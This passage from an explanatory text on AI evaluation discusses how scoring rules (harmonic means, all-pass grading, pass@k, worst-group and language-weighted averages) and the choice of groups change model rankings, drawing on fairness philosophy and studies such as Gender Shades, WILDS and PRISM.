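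The scoring rule only partly explains why the two benchmarks disagree. Their official rankings conflict on nine pairs, and scoring both by GSO's rule still leaves six conflicts, which must come from the tasks and the agents' work on them. GSO's rule suits a team that would accept only expert-level patches. It is too strict for someone who would be happy with a program that runs twice as fast, even if an expert could have made it three times as fast.

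### Does one failed criterion spoil the work?

Even a harmonic mean can hide a failure. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes one case run at 0.75 times its original speed and another at 1,000 times. The harmonic mean is 1.5, which could suggest that both cases got faster. An evaluator who wants to rule out slowdowns has to add a separate condition that no case runs slower than before.

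*All-pass grading* gives credit for an item only if the model meets every criterion. In SARC Triples, a task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, models judge whether each of three online replies is sarcastic. Guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 38.5%, which would correspond to about 73% accuracy on each reply if the three judgments were independent and equally hard.

All-pass grading can reverse a ranking. Suppose model J meets nine of ten criteria on every job, while model K meets all ten on half of the jobs and six on the rest. J wins 90% to 80% on the average share of criteria met, but K wins 50% to 0% under all-pass grading.

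Which result is more useful depends on what a nearly finished job is worth. A tax return with one wrong figure may be worse than none, because the client might file it, so all-pass grading seems right. A market report that lacks one chart is still useful, because a person can add the chart in a few minutes. All-pass grading also fails the whole job if it misses any criterion, so a badly chosen font would count as much as an invented source. It usually makes more sense to require the essential criteria and average the others, as AutomationBench-AA does with its guardrails.

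### One success or every success

The same question comes up when a model attempts each problem several times. If a model has a chance q of solving a problem and its k attempts are independent, then

At least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k

All successes = q^k

The first measure is commonly called pass@k. With a success rate of 70%, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Attempts | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
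|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 5.8% |

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves the same 70% of problems and never solves the others would score 70% under either scoring rule. A model with an 80% chance of solving any problem on each attempt would score higher than that if one success in three were enough, but only 51% if all three attempts had to succeed.

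Real models differ in this way too. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard for one attempt and for the best of eight:

| Model | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 21.0% |

GPT-OSS scores highest on one attempt and lowest on the best of eight, although it trails Llama there by too little to mean much. It gained little from extra attempts because it mostly solved the same problems each time. If the one-attempt scores are averages over the same eight attempts, GPT-OSS solved at least 6% of the problems all eight times, and probably more, while Llama did so on at most about 6%. Requiring eight successes would therefore favor GPT-OSS. Many of its failures may have had little to do with reasoning, since the testers couldn't extract an answer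 from 58% of its outputs.

Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs needs only one proof that passes. Software is a less clear case. Ma and colleagues score a single submission because human reviewers could not go through many versions of each patch, and because an agent can already test and revise its work before submitting. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* found that for 354 of the 411 SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference results held up on other machines, at least one of ten public submissions matched the expert. None of the eight submissions in the table above beat the expert on more than 259 of the full 498 tasks. The higher figure is relevant to a team with automatic tests and a timer, which could run several agents and keep the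 fastest correct patch. For an agent that issues refunds without supervision, success on every attempt is the better measure, because each customer gets only one of its attempts.

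## Should the average or the worst-served group decide?

Suppose the three tasks in the invented example stand for three groups of users: people who ask questions in English, programmers, and people who ask questions in Swahili. A model's *worst-group score* is its score for the group it serves worst. If s(m,g) is the score of model m for group g, then

W(m) = min s(m,g)

where the minimum runs over all the groups. This is the extreme case of the power mean, applied to people instead of tasks. By this standard C wins with 60, against 35 for B and 30 for A. On the mean, B wins if the groups count equally, and A wins if they count in proportion to 800, 150 and 50 users.

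### Harsanyi, Rawls and the unknown user

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person in that position would choose the option with the highest average utility, because that average is their own expected utility. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning odds and would not gamble with their life prospects, so they would want the worst-off to do as well as possible.

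Much of the dispute is about whether to assign odds to belonging to each group. A company choosing a model can usually count its users, which favors Harsanyi's average. But the count may mislead, because Swahili speakers will stay away from a product that serves them badly. Rawls also intended his rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Choosing a chatbot for one company looks more like the doctor's decision than choosing one for every government office in a country does.

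Someone can accept Harsanyi's argument and still reject the average score, because the argument is about utility and a test score is not utility. Suppose a model is useless to a group if it scores below 50, and good enough above that. Then C is the only model that serves all three groups, so averaging utility selects C, as Rawls's rule does. If the threshold is 75, B serves two groups, A serves one and C serves none, so B has the highest average utility.

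*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) gives a reason to rank models by their minimum score that even a utilitarian could accept. If the evaluator doesn't know who will use a model, the one with the highest minimum has the highest guaranteed average over users. C's average can't fall below 60, while A's could fall to 30. But this assumes that every user might be a Swahili speaker. If the evaluator knows that Swahili speakers will make up at most 30% of users, B has the highest guaranteed average, at 66.5 to C's 61.4 and A's 51. C's is highest again only if the share of Swahili speakers could exceed about 42%.

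Choudhury and Deshpande also restate a result from economics that derives the use of the minimum score from a preference for smaller gaps between groups. The derivation assumes most of its conclusion, because one of its premises is that, all else equal, scores of 31 and 32 for two groups are better than 30 and 90.

*Prioritarianism*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in the 1990s, falls between Harsanyi's and Rawls's views. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it. (Choudhury and Deshpande use the term for Rawls's rule, which allows no such outweighing.) A power mean with an exponent p below 1 works this way.

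### A costly gain and a pointless equality

These views lead to different judgments about two possible changes to model B. One change raises the score for Swahili speakers by one point and lowers it by five points for everyone else. The other makes the model perform equally badly for all groups.

| | English | Coding | Swahili | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 35 | 65.0 | 56.0 | 35 |
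| One point up, five down | 75 | 75 | 36 | 62.0 | 55.1 | 36 |
| Equally bad | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34 |

If a change raises the worst-served group's score by one point but lowers the other groups' scores, the minimum rises, and it would still rise if the other groups lost 40 points each. The mean falls. Moderate prioritarians, who give some extra weight to worse-off groups, would also reject the change. The power mean rises only when p is below about −2, which gives the weakest group more priority than the harmonic mean (p = −1) does. Rejecting the change seems right for most products, since one more correct answer in a hundred is a small gain for anyone.

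Making the model equally bad for every group raises Parfit's *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, the change is an improvement in at least one respect, even though every group is worse off. Some egalitarians accept this and reply that equality is only one value among several. The objection doesn't apply to Rawls's rule here, because the rule compares only the lowest scores, and the lowest score falls from 35 to 34. But the rule also ranks scores of 80, 80 and 35 as equal to scores of 35, 35 and 35. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend breaking such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

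In practice, measures of evenness can favor a system that does worse both on average and for the worst-served groups. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recognition contest whose main test covered 149 languages. One of its six measures was the standard deviation of a system's error rates across languages. The model XLSR-53 had the lowest of the nine baselines, 19.4 compared with 25.2 for XEUS. Yet XEUS made fewer errors on average (40.2% of characters against 51.9%) and in its 15 worst languages (82.5% against 92.8%), so it is hard to see whom XLSR-53's evenness would benefit.

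Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that the older models mBERT and mT5-Base performed more evenly across languages than GPT-4 but worse overall. *GlobalBench* (2023) has an inequality score that is zero whenever performance is equal across all languages, however poor, but sensibly reports it alongside a measure of usefulness.

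### Training for the worst group

The worst-group score became prominent in machine learning partly as a way to catch shortcuts. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds in the training images appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed one on land. A network that relied on the background would get most images right but fail on waterbirds on land. In a second dataset, CelebA, the network had to recognize blond hair, and the rarest group was blond men.

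Standard training minimizes the average error. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with *group-robust training*, which minimizes the error of whichever group currently has the highest. These are the accuracies on new images:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group-robust, usual settings | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
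| Group-robust, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Changing the objective made no difference on CelebA at first. The networks were so large that they fitted nearly every training image, including those of the rarest group, so the new objective had nothing to improve. The failures appeared only on new images. A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, prevented the perfect fit and forced the network to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. With the standard objective, however, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA.

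On CelebA, group-robust training with the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy by 45.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.3, a trade that all but the strictest utilitarians would probably accept. Stopping early instead of using the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy by another 1.6 points but lowered the average by another 1.7. On Waterbirds, the same switch raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered the average by 3.4. Choosing between the average and the worst group's score is difficult only when deciding whether to make that switch.

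Several members of the same team then helped to build a benchmark around such failures. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets on which models do worse when conditions change, and chose a scoring rule for each:

- For identifying land use from satellite images, the score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. In one example, a model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% from Africa, so it scored 32.8%.
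- For estimating wealth from satellite images, it is the lower of the results for urban and rural areas.
- For detecting toxic comments, it is the lowest rate of correct decisions, on toxic or harmless comments, across eight identities that the comments mention.
- For predicting the star ratings of product reviews, it is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

Koh and colleagues used the ordinary average for finding tumors in tissue from a new hospital. The reasons for using the worst-group score also vary by benchmark. In the toxicity test, a low score means that the model misjudges comments about a particular group of people. On Waterbirds, the groups are images of birds, so fairness is not at issue, but a low score is good evidence that a network has learned the background instead of the bird.

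### Which multilingual model is best?

Languages are the most studied case, because developers often want one model to cover dozens of them. Choudhury and Deshpande went back to published comparisons and asked which model would have won if the worst language had decided. On XTREME, a suite of nine multilingual tasks, XLM-R had the highest average on every task. On three of them MMTE, a model built for translation, had the highest minimum:

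| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, minimum | MMTE, average | MMTE, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The three reversals deserve different responses. For parts of speech, MMTE scores 0.3 points lower on average but 27 points higher in the worst language, so it is the better choice under almost any view of fairness. Question answering is a dilemma, because MMTE scores 7 points lower on average and 18 points higher in the worst language. For finding names, MMTE scores 7.1 points lower on average, and its minimum is 3.9 instead of 1.3, which is still useless in practice.

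The criterion can also affect which language developers choose for training. Developers often fine-tune a multilingual model on examples in one language and then use it in others. In one set of results that Choudhury and Deshpande reviewed, Spanish, Greek and Turkish were the best training languages when judged by average accuracy across languages, but Swahili was the best when judged by the minimum. Swahili was usually the language with the lowest accuracy, so training on it probably raised the minimum directly.

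More recent results show similar reversals, though mostly below the top. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play dialogue games, such as Taboo and a negotiation game, in 30 languages. GPT-5.4 came first on both criteria, with an average of 88.8 and a minimum of 74.1, and the next three models also kept their places. But Qwen3.6-35B moves from seventh to fifth if the lowest score decides:

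| Model | Average of 30 languages | Lowest score (Irish for all three) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 53.0 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9 | 32.4 |

In speech recognition, two baselines in the contest that Chen and colleagues describe show a larger reversal. Whisper had a lower average error rate than XLSR-53 (43.2% against 51.9%) but a much higher rate in its 15 worst languages (122.9% against 92.8%). The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert characters that nobody spoke. Whisper's training data lacked some of the languages, whereas the organizers had fine-tuned XLSR-53 on data that covered most of them. For an earlier version of the benchmark, *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported the error rate in the single worst language, to encourage methods that leave no language "behind". In one experiment, the design with the lowest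 average error rate (16.6%) had a rate of 69.8% in its worst language, while another design averaged 20.4% and had 61.5% in its worst.

For a public institution, the law may settle part of the question. Hakimov and colleagues cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which anyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the treaty languages must get an answer in that language. Irish speakers have this right no matter how few they are, and a model's excellent German can't make up for poor Irish. That suggests requiring an adequate score in each of the 24 languages, then choosing the model with the highest average among those that pass.

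### Counting languages or counting speakers

An average over languages still needs weights. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), a leaderboard, averages each model's scores over all its languages by default, though users can select the ones they care about. This gives a language with a million speakers as much weight as one with a billion. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that makes the choice explicit. If language l has n(l) speakers, its weight is

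d(l) = n(l)^τ / Σ n(k)^τ

where the sum runs over all languages k. The combined score is

M(τ) = Σ d(l) × u(l)

where u(l) is the performance in language l divided by the best possible performance. At τ = 0 every language counts equally, and at τ = 1 every speaker does. In between, a language with 100 times as many speakers as another gets 10 times the weight if τ is 0.5.

Say English and Swahili are the only languages in the invented example, and English has 16 times as many speakers:

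| τ | Weight of English | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 70.0 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 78.0 | 71.0 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 94% | 86.5 | 77.4 | 64.7 |

C wins when languages count equally, but A overtakes it once τ exceeds about 0.07.

At τ = 0, all languages get equal weight, so each Swahili speaker in this example counts 16 times as much as each English speaker. One can defend this by arguing that a language is worth preserving for its own sake, or that its speakers have a claim as a community. Choudhury and Deshpande treat languages as entities in their own right, partly because existing tests give little information about how useful a model is to its users. Someone who cares only about individuals would naturally start from τ = 1, perhaps with extra priority for people whom current models serve badly. The exponent can't express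 that priority, because it sets weights only by a language's number of speakers. Even at τ = 0, a high score in English can make up for a low score in Swahili.

The exponent τ also affects what developers should work on. Blasi and colleagues calculated which languages would raise the global score most if their technology improved. With τ near 1, the list included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favored languages that are both widely spoken and poorly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near 0 favored those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Blasi and colleagues also counted untested languages as having no usable technology, whereas a leaderboard that averages only the languages it tests gives the others no weight.

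An evaluator who averages over users also gives each language a weight. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of people's chats with models on a public website in 2023. English made up 76.3% of the conversations and Chinese 1.8%, compared with estimated shares of 25.9% and 19.4% among internet users. Nobody chose the resulting weights, which gave English about 42 times as much weight as Chinese.

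### The trouble with a minimum

A group's score can be the lowest by chance, even if the model serves that group as well as the others. Suppose a model would get 70% right in every group if the test were long enough. With 50 questions per group, its lowest group score will average about 60% if there are ten groups and about 56% if there are 30. With 1,000 questions per group, the average for 30 groups rises to 67%. Worst-group scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of groups or questions.

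The bias also disadvantages models that score similarly across groups, because any of several groups could come last by chance. If the scores in the invented example were the models' true accuracies, repeating the test with new questions would give C an average minimum of 57 or 58 instead of 60. B's average minimum would stay at 35, because its Swahili score is far below its others.

Faulty or unusually hard questions are a more serious problem, because adding more of them won't help. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average and came first in 55 languages. Other models beat it in the remaining 36, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers, the small model Gemma 3-4B came first with 27% and Gemini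 scored 23%. The questions had four options, so both may have been guessing.

No model scored above 32% in Galician either, although Galician is close to Portuguese, which large models handle well. That looks more like a fault in the questions or the answer key than a failure to understand the language. Such a fault would barely change an average over 91 languages, but it could entirely determine the minimum. Taking a minimum also means comparing scores across languages, which Romanou and colleagues warn against because the exams differ in subject and difficulty.

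Hu and colleagues divide each score by the score that a typical model would get on the same task in the same language, so that a hard exam doesn't count against a model. But a language that every model serves badly then no longer stands out, because a poor score there is typical. A model can therefore do as well as expected by this measure and still serve its users badly.

Evaluators can deal with chance more directly by reporting confidence bounds. C's 60% on 50 Swahili questions has a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%, so a buyer who requires at least 50% for every group can't be sure that C qualifies. With 30 groups, the intervals need to extend about 3.1 standard errors each way, instead of 1.96, to have a 95% chance of all containing the true scores. The evaluator then has to decide which bound must meet the requirement. Using the lower bound protects users but fails good models when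 the test is short, while using the upper bound protects good models but lets bad ones pass. Evaluators who want an unbiased score for the group that looks worst can pick the group using half of the questions and score it on the other half.

Another remedy is to average the lowest αG of G group scores, where α is a chosen fraction. The result equals the minimum when α is 1/G and the ordinary mean when α is 1. Chen and colleagues used the worst 15 of 149 languages, about a tenth, whereas the earlier benchmark had used only the worst one. This average is steadier than a minimum. Unlike the 10th percentile, which Koh and colleagues used for product reviews, it also reflects how bad the very worst results are.

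How many of the lowest-scoring groups to average is also a value judgment. In the dialogue games, Qwen3.6-35B's two-point lead over Nemotron-3-Ultra in Irish comes from a single run of 400 games per model. Qwen also leads on the average of each model's three lowest-scoring languages, 35.7 to 34.3, but Nemotron leads on the average of the lowest six, 40.0 to 38.5. Gemma-4-26B is last of the three on both averages, with 29.2 and 34.7, so someone who cares most about the weakest languages can rule it out without deciding how many to average.

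## Which groups are compared, and who draws the lines?

A worst-group score depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, so it can change while the model stays the same. Suppose half of the Swahili speakers in the invented example live in cities, and model C gets 80% right for them but only 40% for those in villages. C scores 60 for Swahili speakers as a whole, but its worst-group score falls to 40 once the evaluator separates city from village.

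Splitting a group can never raise the worst-group score. If a share q of group g belongs to part g1 and the rest to part g2, and the score is an average over people, then

s(m,g) = q × s(m,g1) + (1 − q) × s(m,g2)

If a benchmark reports only its lowest group score, splitting a group in two can lower the result but never raise it. The group's score is an average of its parts' scores, so at least one part scores no higher than the whole group did. If every answer is its own group, any model that makes a single mistake scores zero. Merging groups can raise the result but never lower it, which gives developers an easy way to look better.

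The score falls further for some models than for others, so a finer division can reverse a ranking. Here two invented models serve four groups of equal size:

| | Young women | Young men | Older women | Older men | Worst group by age or by gender | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Model M | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

L scores 70 for women, men, young people and older people, while M scores only 60 for older people. Grouping people by both gender and age puts M ahead, because L is wrong half the time for young men and for older women.

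### What overall accuracy left out

The best-known real case is from 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These are the error rates in percent:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
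| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7% could not have known that the service was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each service's errors.

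The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3% if the test had used that mix and the error rate within each of the four groups had stayed the same.

Microsoft has the lowest worst-group error under all three groupings, but the order of IBM and Face++ changes. IBM's is lower when people are grouped by gender (20.3% against 21.3%), and Face++'s is lower when they are grouped by skin type (16.5% against 22.4%). When they are grouped by both, the two are effectively tied, because the gap of 0.2 points among about 270 women is roughly half a photograph.

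Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%, when Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at portraits from South Africa. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained some of the errors, but South Africa's were comparable to the European ones.

All three companies had released new versions by the time of a follow-up test in August 2018. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's system, which the first test had not covered, had an overall error rate of 8.7% but was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publishing results by group can push developers to improve them, though nobody knows whether the three companies would have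 made these improvements anyway.

### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Gender Shades*, the separate results for gender and skin type gave some sign of a problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where such results give none. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of the people of each gender and half of each race. It therefore passes a test of equal acceptance rates on race and on gender, even though it rejects every black woman. The term "gerrymandering" comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party, but a classifier can produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

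Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, so 10 attributes give 1,024 groups. One of Kearns and colleagues' experiments used 18 attributes, which would give 262,144. They prove that finding a badly treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine learning methods can often find one in practice.

Their definition of fairness also takes account of a group's size. If α(g) is the group's share of the population and β(g) is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, a fair classifier must satisfy

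α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

for every group in the chosen collection, where γ is the tolerance. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of the population can be at most five points away from the overall rate. A group that makes up 1% can be 100 points away, so the classifier could reject all of its members. Kearns and colleagues say that some allowance for small groups is necessary because data can't pin down their rates. But the formula makes the same allowance when there are plenty of data, which amounts to a judgment that unfairness matters in proportion to the number of people affected.

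Gerrymandering of this kind seems to be common. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments in which standard methods for making classifiers fair often passed on single attributes and failed on combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six language models on race combined with gender or with economic status, and found that outcomes could be uneven across the combined groups even where measured disparity was low. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's score on one set of gender tests fell from 0.576 to 0.507 when the testers added "White" to the cases, and rose to 0.649 when they added "Black".

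Searching through many combinations also produces false alarms. Audits often report a special bias against a combination of attributes if it fares worse than each attribute does alone, but two separate biases can produce that result just by adding up. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested this criterion on simulated data in which no attributes interacted, and it wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 pairs. Their own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09 pairs. They also had 13 open models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas with six attributes, including caste and religion. With these models, their method flagged 3.0% of the pairs, and the largest effects in every model involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation.

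The distinction matters more to someone looking for the cause of a bias than to someone choosing a model by its worst-group score. If a model marks women's job applications down by two points and Muslims' by three, and the two biases don't interact, a Muslim woman still loses five points.

### When people's votes decide the ranking

Some leaderboards rank models by what people prefer, so the evaluator also has to decide whom to ask. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants talked to 21 language models in late 2023 and rated the replies. When the models were ranked using ratings from one region at a time, Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Chance probably explains some of this, because Kirk and colleagues also found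 that samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

One of their experiments simulates letting a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a sample of people, picked the model it rated highest, and checked how much other people liked that model. Other people tended to like the choices of small samples less than those of large ones. In the US data, models chosen by 100 men suited the whole population less well than models chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. Models chosen by 100 white people suited the whole population better than those chosen by a representative sample, but suited people who were not white less well. A likely reason is that white people are the majority, so a sample drawn only from them measures the majority's taste more precisely. Which sample is better therefore depends on whether the model should be judged by how well it suits people on average or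 how well it suits the worst-served group.

No model suited most people. Even the most popular one in the US was the top choice in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, and those conversations usually included three other models.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the survey company Prolific, for which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models two at a time. Prolific recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans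 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

The leaderboard estimates a baseline skill θ(m) for each model and an adjustment u(m,g) for each group g, then weights the adjustments by census shares w(g):

θ_pop(m) = θ(m) + (1/√3) × Σ w(g) × u(m,g)

The sum runs over the age, ethnic and political groups, and the factor 1/√3 limits the combined effect of the three sets of adjustments. Because the adjustments for each attribute average zero, the baseline θ(m) gives equal weight to the groups within each attribute. The adjusted score moves toward weighting people equally, so large groups count for more. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses part of the same data, in which one ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and another 1,392. Without weights, the first group would have about ten times the influence of the second.

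Census weights suit a government that wants a model for all its citizens. A company whose customers are mostly students would do better to weight by its own users, and might then prefer Magistral. Someone who cares most about badly served minorities would want to see each group's results separately.

HUMAINE's method would also miss the kind of pattern Kearns and colleagues describe, because it only adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. If young Democrats and older Republicans liked a model while older Democrats and young Republicans disliked it, the adjustments for age and politics could all be close to zero.

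### Sorting the questions by culture

Evaluators can sort questions, as well as people, into groups. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers said it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions reviewed, 28% met this threshold. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels.

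Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages on each set of questions and compared these rankings with those based on all 2,850 questions. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the neutral questions, by 3.7 places in total, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive ones.

Culture is only one possible reason for the difference. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so results on them would match the full results more closely even if culture had no effect, and the smaller set of sensitive questions gives noisier scores. The two sets also cover different subjects. The humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and poor at physics would rank higher on the sensitive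 questions than on the neutral ones, whatever it knew about other cultures.

Most of the sensitive questions are about the West, especially the United States, so a model can do well on the Swahili version by knowing American history. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show broad cultural knowledge. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately, which at least lets an evaluator in Kenya decide how much American history should count.

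### Attributes, labels and small groups

The choice of attributes limits what an evaluator can find. HUMAINE's result about age holds only among the three attributes it covers, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that there might be further divisions by gender, education and economic status. An audit designed in the US would probably leave out caste, which Rahul and colleagues included because they were studying India.

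Someone also has to assign people to categories. For *Gender Shades*, annotators judged the politicians' gender from names, titles and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories change between countries and over time, and people in the same category can have very different skin. They still had to draw a line between "lighter" and "darker", and put it in the middle of the scale. In PRISM, people described their own ethnicity and religion, but the researchers then sorted these descriptions into broader categories for analysis.

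Whether it is better for people to classify themselves or for others to classify them depends on what might cause the unequal results. A camera responds to a person's skin regardless of how they identify, so having someone else judge skin type makes sense for face analysis. For opinions about chatbots, how people see themselves is probably more relevant, and a stranger's guess would add errors.

Scores for small groups are imprecise however the evaluator defines the groups. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) had only 17 people in its Asian group and warns readers to treat the estimates cautiously. If 17 people split about evenly on a yes-or-no question, the 95% confidence interval extends about 24 percentage points each way. An evaluator can leave out such a group or merge it with another, but the merged score may not describe either group.

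Recruiting more people is the best solution to small samples when the evaluator can afford it. HUMAINE collected at least 1,848 comparisons for each of its 22 groups. Inventing more personas costs less. Rahul and colleagues left out pairs of attributes with fewer than 50 personas, and some of the remaining groups were still too small to reveal much. When they created matched personas that differed only in the attributes of interest, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the original test had missed. If an evaluator can't get more data, it is better to report that a group's result is unknown than to let readers assume it is fine.

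### Legal categories or groups found from errors?

One reason to use the categories in discrimination law is that everyone knows them before the test, so neither the developer nor the evaluator can pick groups afterward to get the result they want. This also keeps scores comparable across models. The categories have some democratic authority too, because legislatures chose them in response to actual discrimination.

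But a fixed list protects only the groups that its writers thought of. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's 2017 rules on hate speech, which protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes, such as race, sex and religion. Black women were therefore protected, but black children would not have been, because age was not on the quoted list.

Evaluators can instead search the results for groups that a model serves badly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Votes in the same language or language family agreed with each other much more than votes on the same kind of task did. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families, and Grok 4 came last of 52 among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages,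 the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Dividing the votes only by task would have hidden most of this disagreement. Some language groups had as few as 50 votes, so part of the movement must be chance, but random groups of votes showed much smaller differences between models.

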